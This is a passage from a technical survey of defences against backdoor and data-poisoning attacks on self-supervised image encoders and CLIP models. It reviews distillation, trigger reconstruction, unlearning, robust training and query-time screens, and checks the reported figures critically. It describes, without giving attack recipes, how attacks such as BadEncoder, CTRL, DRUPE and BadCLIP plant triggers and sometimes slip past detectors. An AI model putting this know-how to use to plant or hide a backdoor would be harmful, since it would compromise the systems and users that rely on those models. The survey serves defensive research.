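Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tried to manage with 5%, or 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. They adapted neural attention distillation, a defence for models trained with labels. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored encoder on the clean images and freezes it as the teacher. The original backdoored encoder serves as the student. Both networks then process the same clean images, and at each layer l the defender reduces the C feature maps to one attention map:

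$$Q^l = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |A_i^l|^p$$

Here A_i^l is the i-th feature map and p is a power that emphasises strong responses. The attention map shows where in the picture the layer responds most. Training adjusts the student until its maps match the teacher's, which is meant to align neurons that react to the trigger with those that respond to ordinary content.

Han, Song and colleagues report that distillation cut attack success from 80.87% to 27.51%, for a loss of 6.35 points of accuracy. The first figure averages two attacks, whereas the second covers BadEncoder alone. Their detailed results, averaged over three downstream tasks, separate the attacks:

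- Against BadEncoder, attack success fell from 99.2% to 27.5%, and clean accuracy from 75.9% to 69.5%.
- Against Saha and colleagues' data poisoning, attack success fell from 62.0% to 9.3%, and clean accuracy from 72.8% to 70.7%.

The method thus did much better against data poisoning than the headline suggests. But it did worse against BadEncoder than the fine-tuned teacher alone, which had an attack success rate of 21.6% and an accuracy of 68.0%. The student began with the backdoor in its weights, and distillation did not fully remove it.

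The student's starting point therefore matters. A student with random weights cannot inherit the backdoor through its weights, but it has to learn everything from a few thousand images. As a compromise, Han, Song and colleagues also tried briefly pretraining the student on the clean images before distillation. With the same fine-tuned teacher, this lowered attack success under BadEncoder to 15.3%, with 68.8% accuracy, while an untrained student had 17.5% attack success and 70.2% accuracy. The untrained student did less well with some of the other teachers, and its average accuracy fell to 53.0% with one of them.

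### MIMIC: distilling into an empty encoder

MIMIC, the method that Han, Sun and colleagues propose, uses a student with random weights and takes the backdoored encoder itself as the teacher. It needs 2,000 clean images, 4% of CIFAR-10. The student minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

L_0 is the cosine distance between the student's and the teacher's features for the same image. L_1 is the usual contrastive loss, which lets the student learn directly from the clean images. L_2 compares attention maps layer by layer. The constants λ_1 and λ_2 balance the three losses.

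MIMIC estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the final features, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It gives layers with more mutual information more weight in L_2, because Han, Sun and colleagues expect them to contain most of the useful knowledge. They prove that mutual information rises towards the last layer, but the proof applies to any network in which each layer depends only on the one before, so it doesn't show that later layers are freer of the backdoor. For that claim, they rely on measurements from a poisoned encoder, where mutual information rose with depth on clean images and stayed negligible on triggered ones.

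One of their ablations casts doubt on the reasoning behind distillation. When they trained the student without the attention loss and the layer weights, attack success was still 69.0%. That student started from random weights and saw only clean images, yet it must have acquired the backdoor by imitating the teacher's features.

The full method did much better, reducing average attack success across six combinations of pretraining and downstream data from 97.7% to 8.1% under BadEncoder and from 50.7% to 9.8% under Saha and colleagues' attack. These final rates overstate the remaining danger because Han, Sun and colleagues count every triggered image assigned to the target class, including images that belong there. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier would score 10%. They observe that an unattacked classifier assigns a similar share of triggered images to the target.

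Average accuracy under BadEncoder rose slightly, from 76.3% to 76.8%, but only because of large gains on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. On the other four combinations, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

A user may not know whether an encoder has a backdoor, so MIMIC's effect on clean encoders matters too. Han, Sun and colleagues report that it lowered a clean encoder's accuracy from 75.3% to 72.2% on STL-10, a small set of everyday photographs, and from 82.4% to 81.3% on the traffic signs, but raised it from 57.0% to 75.3% on SVHN. All three final accuracies match those for the backdoored encoder to two decimal places, which is unlikely for separate training runs. These results are weak evidence until someone repeats the test.

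The defender may not need to be as sure that the data is clean as MIMIC's design implies. When Han, Sun and colleagues deliberately poisoned a quarter of the images in the defender's set, the method still reduced attack success.

### Reconstructing the trigger and training the encoder to ignore it

In another family of repairs, the defender first searches for a pattern that activates the backdoor. The pattern doesn't have to look like the attacker's trigger, as long as it has a similar effect on the features. The defender then pastes the pattern onto clean images and trains the encoder to give each image the same features with and without it.

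Zheng and colleagues' SSL-Cleanse uses clusters in place of labels, as PatchSearch does, but it searches the encoder for a trigger instead of searching the training data for poisoned images. It runs a set of unlabelled images through the encoder, estimates how many clusters their features form, and groups them with k-means. For each cluster, it then tries to construct a small patch that moves images from elsewhere into that cluster. A mask m determines where the patch goes, and a pattern Δ determines its pixel values. Adding the patch to an image x gives

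$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For an image x_i from the cluster under test, SSL-Cleanse adjusts m and Δ to minimise

$$-\cos\big(f(x_i),\,f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term draws the altered image towards the cluster, and the second penalises large masks. A patch with enough pixels can imitate any category, but a much smaller one should be enough to reach a cluster that has a backdoor.

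SSL-Cleanse looks for an unusually small mask by comparing each size s_i with the median:

$$M_i = \frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{median}(|s-\mathrm{median}(s)|)}$$

Suppose five clusters need masks of 390, 400, 410, 420 and 60 pixels. The median is 400, and the absolute differences from it are 10, 0, 10, 20 and 340, with a median of 10. The 60-pixel mask scores 340/14.8, or about 23, while the 420-pixel mask scores 1.3. Zheng and colleagues use a threshold of 2, so the 60-pixel mask indicates a likely backdoor targeting that cluster. They also run a second search that penalises the pattern's strength instead of its area, to detect attacks such as CTRL, which spreads a faint frequency pattern over the whole picture.

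To repair a backdoored encoder, SSL-Cleanse freezes one copy and trains another. It gives each copy a different random view of the same clean image, and half the time it pastes a reconstructed trigger onto the trainable copy's view. The trainable copy must match the frozen copy's features either way, so it learns to ignore the trigger while staying close to the original encoder on clean images.

On ImageNet-100, attack success fell from 32–45% to an average of 0.3% across the two attacks and three pretraining methods. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.9 points. With 10% of the training data, detection took about 20 minutes on two consumer graphics cards, and repair took about 7 minutes.

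Detection is the weak point, because the repair needs a trigger. Zheng and colleagues tested 1,200 encoders, half of them backdoored, and classified 81% correctly. For Saha and colleagues' attack on ImageNet-100, the detector found 108 of 150 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 22 of 150 clean ones. A user who followed the procedure would leave the other 42 backdoored encoders unrepaired.

Zhang and colleagues' SSLDefender does without clusters. A generator network turns random noise into a trigger, and training adjusts the generator so that different images with this trigger receive similar features. An additional mutual-information term helps the search cover a range of possible triggers. SSLDefender then fine-tunes a copy of the encoder on clean data as a teacher S_T and trains the backdoored encoder S with the loss

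$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,W\big(S(x),S(x')\big) + \beta\,W\big(S(x),S_T(x)\big)$$

Here x' is the image x with the recovered trigger, and W measures the distance between two distributions of features. The first term removes the trigger's effect and the second preserves the encoder's behaviour on clean images.

Recovering a good trigger made a large difference. In a test against BadEncoder, attack success fell from 99.0% to 1.9% with the recovered trigger, but only to 41–77% with three random ones. Both parts of the loss also mattered. With only the first part, accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, and with only the second, attack success under BadEncoder remained at 65%.

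Most of Zhang and colleagues' results support their description of the loss of accuracy as slight, but in one test with MoCo, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 64.4%. SSLDefender also depends on suitable clean images. Zhang and colleagues gave it 5% of the clean data, drawn from the test set, which a real user would not have. When they replaced part of that CIFAR-10 data with traffic signs, attack success after repair of Saha and colleagues' backdoor rose from 2.1% to 18.5%, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. With pictures from STL-10, which are more like CIFAR-10, attack success was 15.2% and accuracy was 79.6%. The case for repair is therefore weaker for people who have only the weights, since they are the least likely to have matching data.

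The table compares the four methods on small images. The distillation and MIMIC rows are averages over several downstream tasks, and the other rows are for BYOL encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Attack | Clean data | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention distillation | BadEncoder | 5% | 75.9%, 69.5% | 99.2%, 27.5% |
| Attention distillation | Data poisoning | 5% | 72.8%, 70.7% | 62.0%, 9.3% |
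| MIMIC | BadEncoder | 4% | 76.3%, 76.8% | 97.7%, 8.1% |
| MIMIC | Data poisoning | 4% | 72.9%, 74.5% | 50.7%, 9.8% |
| SSL-Cleanse | Data poisoning | 10% | 83.4%, 82.1% | 48.3%, 1.1% |
| SSLDefender | BadEncoder | 5% | 83.2%, 84.1% | 99.0%, 1.9% |
| SSLDefender | Data poisoning | 5% | 89.4%, 87.4% | 30.9%, 2.1% |

The last column does not rank the methods fairly, because the figures for the two distillation methods include triggered images that truly belong to the target class, while those for SSL-Cleanse and SSLDefender include only misclassified ones. A result near 10% for MIMIC may therefore be about as good as one near 1% for SSL-Cleanse. These evaluations also leave out patched accuracy, so they do not show how many triggered images receive the right label.

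### Machine unlearning

SSL-Cleanse and SSLDefender use "unlearning" to mean training an encoder to ignore a reconstructed trigger. In most research, machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training samples from a finished model. It became prominent through data-protection laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. The owner of a poisoned model first identifies the bad samples and then tries to remove their influence, for example by training the model to do worse on them while preserving its performance on the rest.

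Retraining provides the standard of success. Let A(D) be the model that a training method A produces from a dataset D, and let P be the poisoned samples. An unlearning method U should satisfy

$$U\big(A(D),\,D,\,P\big) \approx A(D\setminus P)$$

The right-hand side is a model trained from scratch without P. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes equivalence to this model as the ideal. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld) explains that retraining without the samples removes their influence completely but takes a lot of computation. Low attack success alone is a weaker standard, since a model could meet it by becoming worse at everything.

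Current unlearning methods fall well short of this standard. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025, revised January 2026), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several practical methods that had worked in other settings. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, and the researchers concluded that these methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

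*MUBox* (2025) reports more mixed results for image classifiers trained with labels. The results vary greatly with the attack and its settings, even though the experiments assume that the owner has already identified all the poison. One method preserved test accuracy when it had to forget 2,500 mislabelled images, but not 5,000. Another balanced accuracy and forgetting better. Methods may improve, but these results give the owner of a backdoored encoder little assurance that a particular one will work.

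Retraining is a good standard only if the owner has found nearly all the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, study the case where the owner has found only some of it. Retraining then fails because the remaining samples teach the new model the same trigger. Their method uses the known samples to try to remove the whole backdoor from the existing model. Unlearning with this method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on.

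Repair has an advantage over retraining when only some of the poisoned samples have been found. Those samples may be enough to identify the trigger, even when deleting them leaves enough poison in the data to plant the backdoor again. PatchSearch's poison classifier relies on the same fact before retraining.

### DIFT: repair during pretraining

A developer who is still pretraining can filter the data and repair the encoder without starting again. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for poisoned images during training, removes the backdoor with a short round of fine-tuning, and finishes pretraining on the remaining data.

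The detector relies on the tendency of poisoned images to have nearly identical features. After each epoch, DIFT measures the distance d_k(x_i) from each image's features to those of its k-th nearest neighbour and calculates the local density:

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{d_k(x_i)}$$

DIFT treats the images in the densest regions as suspects. Some clean images also lie in dense regions, so it compares the suspects with anchors, and needs ten images per class that are known to be clean to serve as these. For each suspect, it calculates the average distance to each class's anchors and keeps the smallest average. A clean image of a dog should be close to the dog anchors, whereas a poisoned image is usually far from the anchors of every class. DIFT removes suspects that are close to a class from the set. After later epochs, it keeps only the suspects that turn up again, until the set stops changing.

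These strict tests miss some of the poisoned samples, so DIFT then uses label spreading. It labels the suspects as poisoned and the anchors as clean, then passes these labels to similar samples in the rest of the dataset. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, this raised recall considerably but sometimes lowered precision.

Next, DIFT uses the detected images to break up the dense cluster that they form. If x_i now stands for the features of the i-th of n detected images, the encoder minimises

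$$L_{ft} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{|x_i-x_j|^2+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|^2$$

The first term pushes the poisoned images apart. The second keeps their features from growing without limit, and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. This step takes little compute because it involves few images. DIFT then resets the learning-rate schedule and completes the remaining epochs on the filtered data.

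The fine-tuning step is essential. Zhu and colleagues left it out of a SimCLR run on CIFAR-10, in which they removed the poison partway through and trained on clean data for the many remaining epochs. The final attack success rate was still 86.4%. With the step included, attack success fell from 99.0% to 2.0%, and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.0%.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison on three datasets with three pretraining methods, using CTRL as the attack and a poison rate of 1%. DIFT reduced attack success to between 0% and 5.3% in all nine cases. Filtering and retraining left it between 37% and 75%, or between 13% and 35% with an added pruning step. DIFT lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 to 4.4 points on ImageNet-100, where filtering and retraining lowered it by about the same amount.

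These results do not show that DIFT is better than retraining after a good filter. The retraining baseline used DBSCAN, a general clustering algorithm, to find poison instead of PatchSearch or DIFT's own detector. The attack still had a high success rate after retraining, as one would expect from Schoepf and Foster's argument if the filter missed too much poison. A fairer comparison would train a new encoder from scratch on the dataset that DIFT filtered.

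DIFT's savings in computation follow more directly from its design, because it completes one pretraining schedule instead of PatchSearch's two, with extra work for detection and fine-tuning. But the developer must have the training data, control the run from the start, and know the classes well enough to supply ten clean examples of each. ImageNet-100 requires 1,000 labelled images, less than 1% of the training set. For an uncurated web collection, the developer would first have to decide what the classes are.

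## The case for keeping all the data

PatchSearch deletes roughly one clean image for every poisoned one, and DIFT also finishes pretraining on a reduced dataset. Other defences keep all the data. Some change the training method so that the encoder does not learn the backdoor from the poisoned images. Others leave the encoder as it is and check each image that a user submits to it.

Deleting poisoned samples requires a filter to classify every image as poisoned or clean. If the filter misses too much poison, retraining plants the backdoor again, and if it is too strict, the developer loses clean data. A training method that weakens the influence of every small patch doesn't require this classification, so the developer can keep all the data. It also needs no separate detection model, so the developer pretrains once instead of twice.

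### Pasting crops of other images

i-CutMix is the simplest such method. During training, it cuts a crop from a randomly chosen image j and pastes it over part of image i. If a share λ of the resulting picture still comes from image i, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell_i + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_j$$

where ℓ_i is the usual loss for matching the picture to image i, and ℓ_j is the loss for matching it to image j. If the crop covers 30% of the picture, the first image gets a weight of 0.7 and the second gets 0.3.

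Tejankar and colleagues trained encoders with i-CutMix on poisoned data without deleting anything. With ViT-B and 0.5% poison, attack success fell from 34.5% to 4.9%, and accuracy on patched images rose from 46.9% to 72.2%. With BYOL, attack success fell from 42.0% to 7.4%. Few defences improve accuracy on clean images, but this one raised it by about five points for the two MoCo encoders and half a point for BYOL. The backdoor was weaker but still present in the ViT-B encoder, which made 242 false positives on patched images, against 15 for a clean encoder trained with i-CutMix.

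To find out which part of i-CutMix does the work, they changed one component at a time, with the Rottweiler as target:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Patched accuracy | False positives on patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without i-CutMix | 70.5% | 42.9% | 1,412 |
| Full i-CutMix | 75.6% | 70.5% | 268 |
| Pasted crops, ordinary loss | 71.4% | 68.7% | 104 |
| Pasted black boxes | 71.5% | 42.3% | 1,333 |
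| Pasted random noise | 70.5% | 46.7% | 1,480 |

Covering part of the image with black boxes or noise barely affected the attack, although this must sometimes have hidden the trigger. To weaken the attack, the pasted material has to come from another image. The weighted loss mainly improves accuracy, and the attack was weaker without it.

Tejankar and colleagues believe that i-CutMix forces the encoder to use the whole image by pasting in crops from other photographs. These crops contain real objects, so an encoder that relied on one small region would often match the picture to the wrong image. Consistent with this explanation, their PatchSearch scores for clean encoders show that i-CutMix reduced the total influence of individual patches by 71.3% for BYOL and 45.4% for ViT-B.

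The ablation is also consistent with a second explanation. Some crops come from poisoned Rottweiler images and carry the trigger square onto pictures of other things. Under the ordinary loss, the encoder must still match such a picture to its background image, which teaches it to ignore the square. Under the weighted loss, it must also partly match the picture to the Rottweiler, which might be why full i-CutMix left more false positives. Black boxes and noise cannot separate the two explanations because they never contain the trigger, but crops taken only from clean images would.

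A developer could also switch to a pretraining method that is harder to attack. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden parts of an image instead of matching two views of it. Tejankar and colleagues pretrained one on poisoned data and fine-tuned it on 1% of the labels. It averaged 98 false positives on patched images across four target categories, while their fine-tuned MoCo v3 encoder averaged 686 across ten. However, MAE needs more labels after pretraining. When they fine-tuned the official ImageNet models on 1% of the labels, MAE reached 51.5% accuracy and MoCo v3 reached 64.5%.

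### Training on poisoned image-caption pairs

When an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of other things and captions them as the target, the defender can use the mismatch between picture and caption to find the poisoned pairs, but only early in training. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) found that after one epoch of training on data with 0.01% poison, a CLIP model could no longer be used to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones.

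*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced RoCLIP, which breaks up the image-caption pairs. It keeps a large, changing pool of random captions and trains each image to match the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A clean picture of a cat will usually be matched with another caption about cats. A cat picture with the trigger and a caption about planes will be matched with either a caption about cats or an unrelated one, because early in training its features are not close to those of plane captions. RoCLIP also alters the images and captions at random, which makes the poisoned pairs harder to learn. However, it also trains many clean images on captions written for other pictures, and Yang and colleagues report that accuracy can drop considerably when RoCLIP defends against more poison.

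Their own method, SafeCLIP, uses the original captions but decides when each pair may train the link between pictures and text:

1. For five epochs, SafeCLIP trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. The triggered cat moves towards other cats, and its false caption moves towards other captions about planes.
2. It then trains on all the pairs once with the normal CLIP loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This links large groups of similar pictures and captions while leaving the poisoned pairs far apart.
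3. It measures the cosine similarity of each picture and its caption, and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results (a Gaussian mixture model). Pairs with very high similarity form the safe set, and the others form the risky set.
4. For the rest of training, the safe pairs get the CLIP loss. The risky images and captions continue to train their own encoders separately. SafeCLIP updates the safe set as it goes and gradually enlarges it.

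The first step could backfire if images with the same trigger clustered together. SafeCLIP therefore matches each image to its nearest neighbour in a random pool of other images, so that triggered images are paired with more varied ones. The order of the steps matters too. The repair method CleanCLIP applies the image-only, text-only and CLIP losses together, and Yang and colleagues note that using it on poisoned data can strengthen the attack. The image-only loss clusters the triggered images, which makes it easier for the CLIP loss to link them to the false captions.

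In tests, the poison rate in the safe set was as low as 0.000375%. With up to 0.15% of the data poisoned, the success rate of backdoor attacks fell from as high as 100% to 0% on three datasets. The picture and caption of a clean pair that lands in the risky set both still contribute to training, and the pair may join the safe set later.

SafeCLIP sorts the data, so it is closer to filtering than i-CutMix is. It also depends on the poisoned images having false captions. If an attacker pasted the square onto photos of Rottweilers with accurate captions, the pairs would match and could enter the safe set early. Saha and colleagues used this kind of poisoning on images without captions.

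### Screening images at the time of use

A user who has only the encoder's weights can't change how it was trained, but can check whether its features fit the image. For example, when the trigger is added to a picture of a cat, a backdoored encoder produces the features of a plane, although the picture still looks like a cat.

DeDe, a detector by Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, tries to rebuild the picture from its features. The user trains a decoder on unlabelled images, either from the pretraining data or from a public dataset. The images need not be perfectly clean. Features alone contain too little detail to rebuild a picture, so the decoder also sees a few small patches of the original. For an image x with features f(x), DeDe measures the error

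$$\ell(x) = \big\lVert x - h_d\big(f(x),\,h_e(M\odot x)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where M hides most of the picture, h_e encodes the visible patches and h_d is the decoder. By default, DeDe hides 90% of the picture during training and 99% at the time of use, so that the result depends mostly on the features. It flags an image if the error exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

*DEFUSE* replaces the decoder with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator. Chen and colleagues fine-tune the generator to take the suspect encoder's features in place of a text prompt. Because the generator has already been trained to produce natural images, it can turn the features into a realistic picture of whatever they describe. They compare the original with the generated picture using DINOv2, a public image encoder, and flag the original if the cosine similarity is below 0.1. Comparing the pictures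 pixel by pixel would work badly, since two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel. They fine-tuned the generator on clean images from the 900 ImageNet categories outside ImageNet-100. Mixing in up to 30,000 poisoned images, about 3% of the total, made little difference.

The table compares detection results on mixtures in which about half the images carried a trigger. DRUPE modifies an encoder's weights so that the features of triggered images blend in with those of ordinary images, and BadCLIP attacks image-text models with a trigger made of optimised noise. Hou and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, while Chen and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve. On an even mixture, random guessing scores about 0.5 on either measure, and a perfect detector scores 1.

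| Attack | DeDe, original tests (ROC) | DeDe, tests in *DEFUSE* (precision-recall) | DEFUSE (precision-recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | Not tested | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BadEncoder | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Patch with false captions | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadCLIP | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

DeDe did far worse in the second set of tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their larger images, which were 224 pixels wide instead of 64. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues also report using 224-pixel images in their image-text tests, where DeDe detected the caption attack perfectly. The visible patches may be part of the problem. On small traffic-sign images with a 4-pixel trigger, Chen and colleagues found that DeDe's decoder could rebuild the picture well even when the features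 were wrong. The detection score fell to 0.82, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

Triggered images rarely make up half of real queries, so a screen's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. Against BadCLIP, DeDe caught 85.0% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 14.9% of clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 queries carried a trigger, DeDe would catch 85 of them and also flag about 1,475 clean images, so only about one in 18 flagged images would carry a trigger. DEFUSE has the same problem. It caught 85.2% of Saha and colleagues' triggered images with 81.0% precision, which on an even mixture of clean and triggered images means flagging about a fifth of the clean ones.

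Accuracy figures can hide the loss of clean images to filtering. When Hou and colleagues used DeDe to screen both the training and test images of a downstream classifier, attack success fell below 5% for four attacks and to 30.5% for BadCLIP. Clean accuracy rose slightly for three of the attacks, fell by less than two points for CTRL, and fell from 82.8% to 81.6% for BadCLIP. The BadCLIP drop would be hard to keep that small if the clean images DeDe rejected counted as errors, so the accuracy figure probably excludes them.

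A screen can try to correct the features instead of rejecting the image. DEFUSE's version blocks most attacks but leaves accuracy on triggered images below 30%. *The Platonic Defense* does much better. It builds on evidence that large encoders, trained separately, come to represent images in similar ways. Chen and colleagues run each image through the suspect encoder and through two trusted ones, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2, an image-text model. A small network converts all the features to a common form and scores their agreement:

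$$-E = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

Here h_s comes from the suspect encoder, h_k comes from the k-th of K trusted encoders, and α and β are learned constants. The network learns to give a high score when all the features come from the same clean image and a low score when they come from different images. This training requires no poisoned examples. A second network learns to remove noise added to the suspect encoder's features, using the trusted features as a guide. In use, it moves suspicious features towards values that agree with the trusted encoders.

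Across seven attacks on image encoders, detection had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.94. Correction reduced attack success from 99.2% to 3.4% on average and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean images was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence. The weakest result was against the Noisy Alignment attack, which still succeeded 18.2% of the time. For two attacks on image-text models, success fell to 0%, and accuracy was 54.8% on triggered images and 64.0% on clean ones.

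A user who trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP2 could use them instead of the suspect encoder. The small gain in clean accuracy suggests that some of the corrected features' quality comes from these trusted models. The defence therefore makes most sense for a user whose other software already depends on the suspect encoder's features.

It also fails if the trusted encoders are compromised. In a test with four encoders, a backdoor in SigLIP2 alone raised attack success from 0% to 25.7%, and backdoors in both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised it to 70.3%. A backdoor in any one of the other three had no such effect.

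All three screens leave the backdoor in the encoder. Anyone who copies the weights without the screen also gets the backdoor, and the owner must keep the screen running for as long as the encoder is in use. The screens also add computation to every query. DeDe adds a pass through its decoder, DEFUSE generates a picture in 20 to 30 steps, and the Platonic Defense runs two more encoders and, when correcting features, a 20-step calculation. Retraining takes a lot of computation, but the developer only has to do it once.

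### Whether robust training is filtering by another route

The theorem by Manoj and Blum that links detection to robust training rests on a precise definition of robustness. Their loss covers every patch the attacker might use:

$$\mathcal{L}(h,S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\sup_{\mathrm{patch}\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbb{1}\{h(\mathrm{patch}(x))\neq y\}\right]$$

The robust loss of a classifier h on a labelled dataset S is the share of examples that at least one patch in the set F can make h misclassify. Robust training succeeds if this loss is low on new data. Filtering succeeds if minimising the same loss on the remaining examples produces a classifier that meets this standard, even if the filter misses some poisoned examples.

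The result shows that a good filter makes robust learning possible if at most a third of the data is poisoned, and that a robust learner can serve as a filter. To filter data in which a fraction α is poisoned, where α is at most one sixth, the learner must tolerate a poisoned fraction of 2α. For example, a learner that tolerates 20% poisoned data can be used to filter data that is 10% poisoned.

Their spam filter example helps explain the second half. The attacker adds an invisible mark to spam emails and labels them "not spam". A robust classifier ignores the mark and classifies them as spam, so its disagreements with the attacker's labels indicate which emails are poisoned.

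Beyond the two classes and the wrong labels, the proof needs several assumptions:

- Some classifier in the family under consideration labels everything correctly.
- The defender knows the set of patches that the attacker can choose from, and none of them changes an example's true class.
- There is enough clean data, and the robust loss is simple enough to estimate from a finite sample.

The equivalence is also about how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only if the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with some linear classifiers. Manoj and Blum leave open how well the approach detects backdoors in deep networks.

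Even under these conditions, the theorem does not show whether filtering or keeping all the data is better. The filters it covers still need robust training afterwards, in which the developer minimises the robust loss on the remaining data. PatchSearch ends with ordinary pretraining instead, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover that method.

Attacks with false captions come closest to the theorem's setting, since a caption acts much like a label. SafeCLIP fits the pattern because, to train safely, it has to produce a set of pairs that is almost free of poison. In Saha and colleagues' attack, by contrast, an encoder that ignores the square will correctly place a triggered Rottweiler among the other Rottweilers, and there is no false label for it to contradict. i-CutMix can therefore weaken that backdoor without revealing which images are poisoned.

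Manoj and Blum also find that whether a backdoor is possible depends on "memorization capacity", the number of extra sets of unusual inputs that a family of classifiers can label arbitrarily while still labelling normal data correctly. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes this as learning two classifiers in one. If the capacity is zero for the patches available to the attacker, no backdoor attack of this kind can succeed. If it is at least one, an attack exists, and the number of poisoned examples it needs does not grow with the amount of clean data. A linear classifier with d input dimensions has a capacity of at least d − s when the real data occupies only s of them. Limiting a model's spare capacity might therefore be an alternative to filtering and robust training, but large encoders probably have a lot of it, and removing it might also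 prevent the model from learning rare categories.

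## Does the retrained model match a clean one and beat rival defences?

Manoj and Blum's theorem doesn't favour either filtering or keeping all the data, so the choice depends on experiments. Two older sets of results on ImageNet-100 have shaped most of the discussion. Tejankar and colleagues published theirs with PatchSearch in 2023, and Qian and colleagues challenged them with PoisonCAM in a 2024 comparison. Both teams agree that retraining on filtered data removes most of the backdoor, but they disagree about how well PatchSearch filters.

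Both teams use the same ten target categories: Rottweiler, tabby cat, ambulance, pickup truck, laptop, goose, pirate ship, gas mask, vacuum cleaner and American lobster. For each category, they poison a copy of the training set, pretrain an encoder on it, filter the data and pretrain again. Because the linear probe learns from only 1% of the labels, about 13 images per category, Tejankar and colleagues train it five times with different random seeds and average the results.

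### PatchSearch against a clean encoder

The table gives Tejankar and colleagues' averages over the ten categories. The clean encoder comes from the original dataset, before any poisoning.

| Final encoder and poison rate | Clean accuracy: clean encoder, PatchSearch | Patched accuracy: clean encoder, backdoored, PatchSearch | Attack success: clean encoder, PatchSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 0.5% | 70.5%, 70.2% | 64.6%, 46.9%, 64.5% | 0.5%, 0.8% |
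| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 1.0% | 70.5%, 70.1% | 64.7%, 37.7%, 63.7% | 0.5%, 1.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2, 0.5% | 49.7%, 49.7% | 46.5%, 40.9%, 46.3% | 0.7%, 0.8% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 65.7%, 66.4% | 60.6%, 35.3%, 61.5% | 0.5%, 0.7% |

In the first row, the backdoor lowered accuracy on patched images by 17.7 points, and retraining recovered 17.6 of those points. On ordinary images, the retrained encoder was 0.3 points less accurate than the clean one.

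That 0.3-point gap is too small to interpret. The clean encoder has exactly the same accuracy on ordinary images in all ten categories, which implies that Tejankar and colleagues pretrained it once and reused it. The ten retrained encoders vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If a clean encoder varies as much from one pretraining run to the next, the difference between one clean run and the average of ten retrained ones has a standard deviation of about

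$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + \frac{0.4^2}{10}} \approx 0.42$$

so chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.3. The BYOL row points the same way. The retrained encoder beat the clean one by 0.7 points, but so did the backdoored encoder, at 66.5%. Poison is unlikely to improve an encoder, so the single clean run probably came out a little low.

Results for individual categories differ somewhat from the averages. With ViT-B and 0.5% poison, the retrained encoder for the vacuum cleaner made 128 false positives on patched images, the most of any category, but the clean encoder made 114 with the same trigger, so very few of the 128 come from a surviving backdoor. The laptop is a clearer case of incomplete removal. Its false positives fell from 2,172 to 93, compared with 39 for the clean encoder, and patched accuracy stayed two points below the clean level.

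At 1.0% poison, every image of the target category carries the trigger, so a filter with 99% recall removes almost the whole category from the pretraining data. After retraining, the encoder wrongly assigned 76 images with the trigger and 43 without it to the target category. The clean encoder made 19 such errors on images without the trigger. Much of the apparent remaining backdoor in the second row may therefore be ordinary misclassification caused by retraining on so few images of the target category.

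Tejankar and colleagues also tested whether the retrained encoder was safe on tasks outside its pretraining data. For each of four dishes, they poisoned 700 pictures from Food101, a dataset of 101 kinds of food, and added them to ImageNet-100. On average, the backdoored BYOL encoder made 3,127 false positives in food classification, and the retrained encoder made 32, close to the clean encoder's 28. Retraining raised patched accuracy from 12.4% to 40.7%. In a single test on CIFAR-10, it cut attack success from 61.9% to 8.2%, compared with 7.4% for a clean encoder. The defence also worked when the attacker pasted the trigger five times on each poisoned image, with patched accuracy of 64.7% after retraining.

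### Against i-CutMix, fine-tuning and distillation

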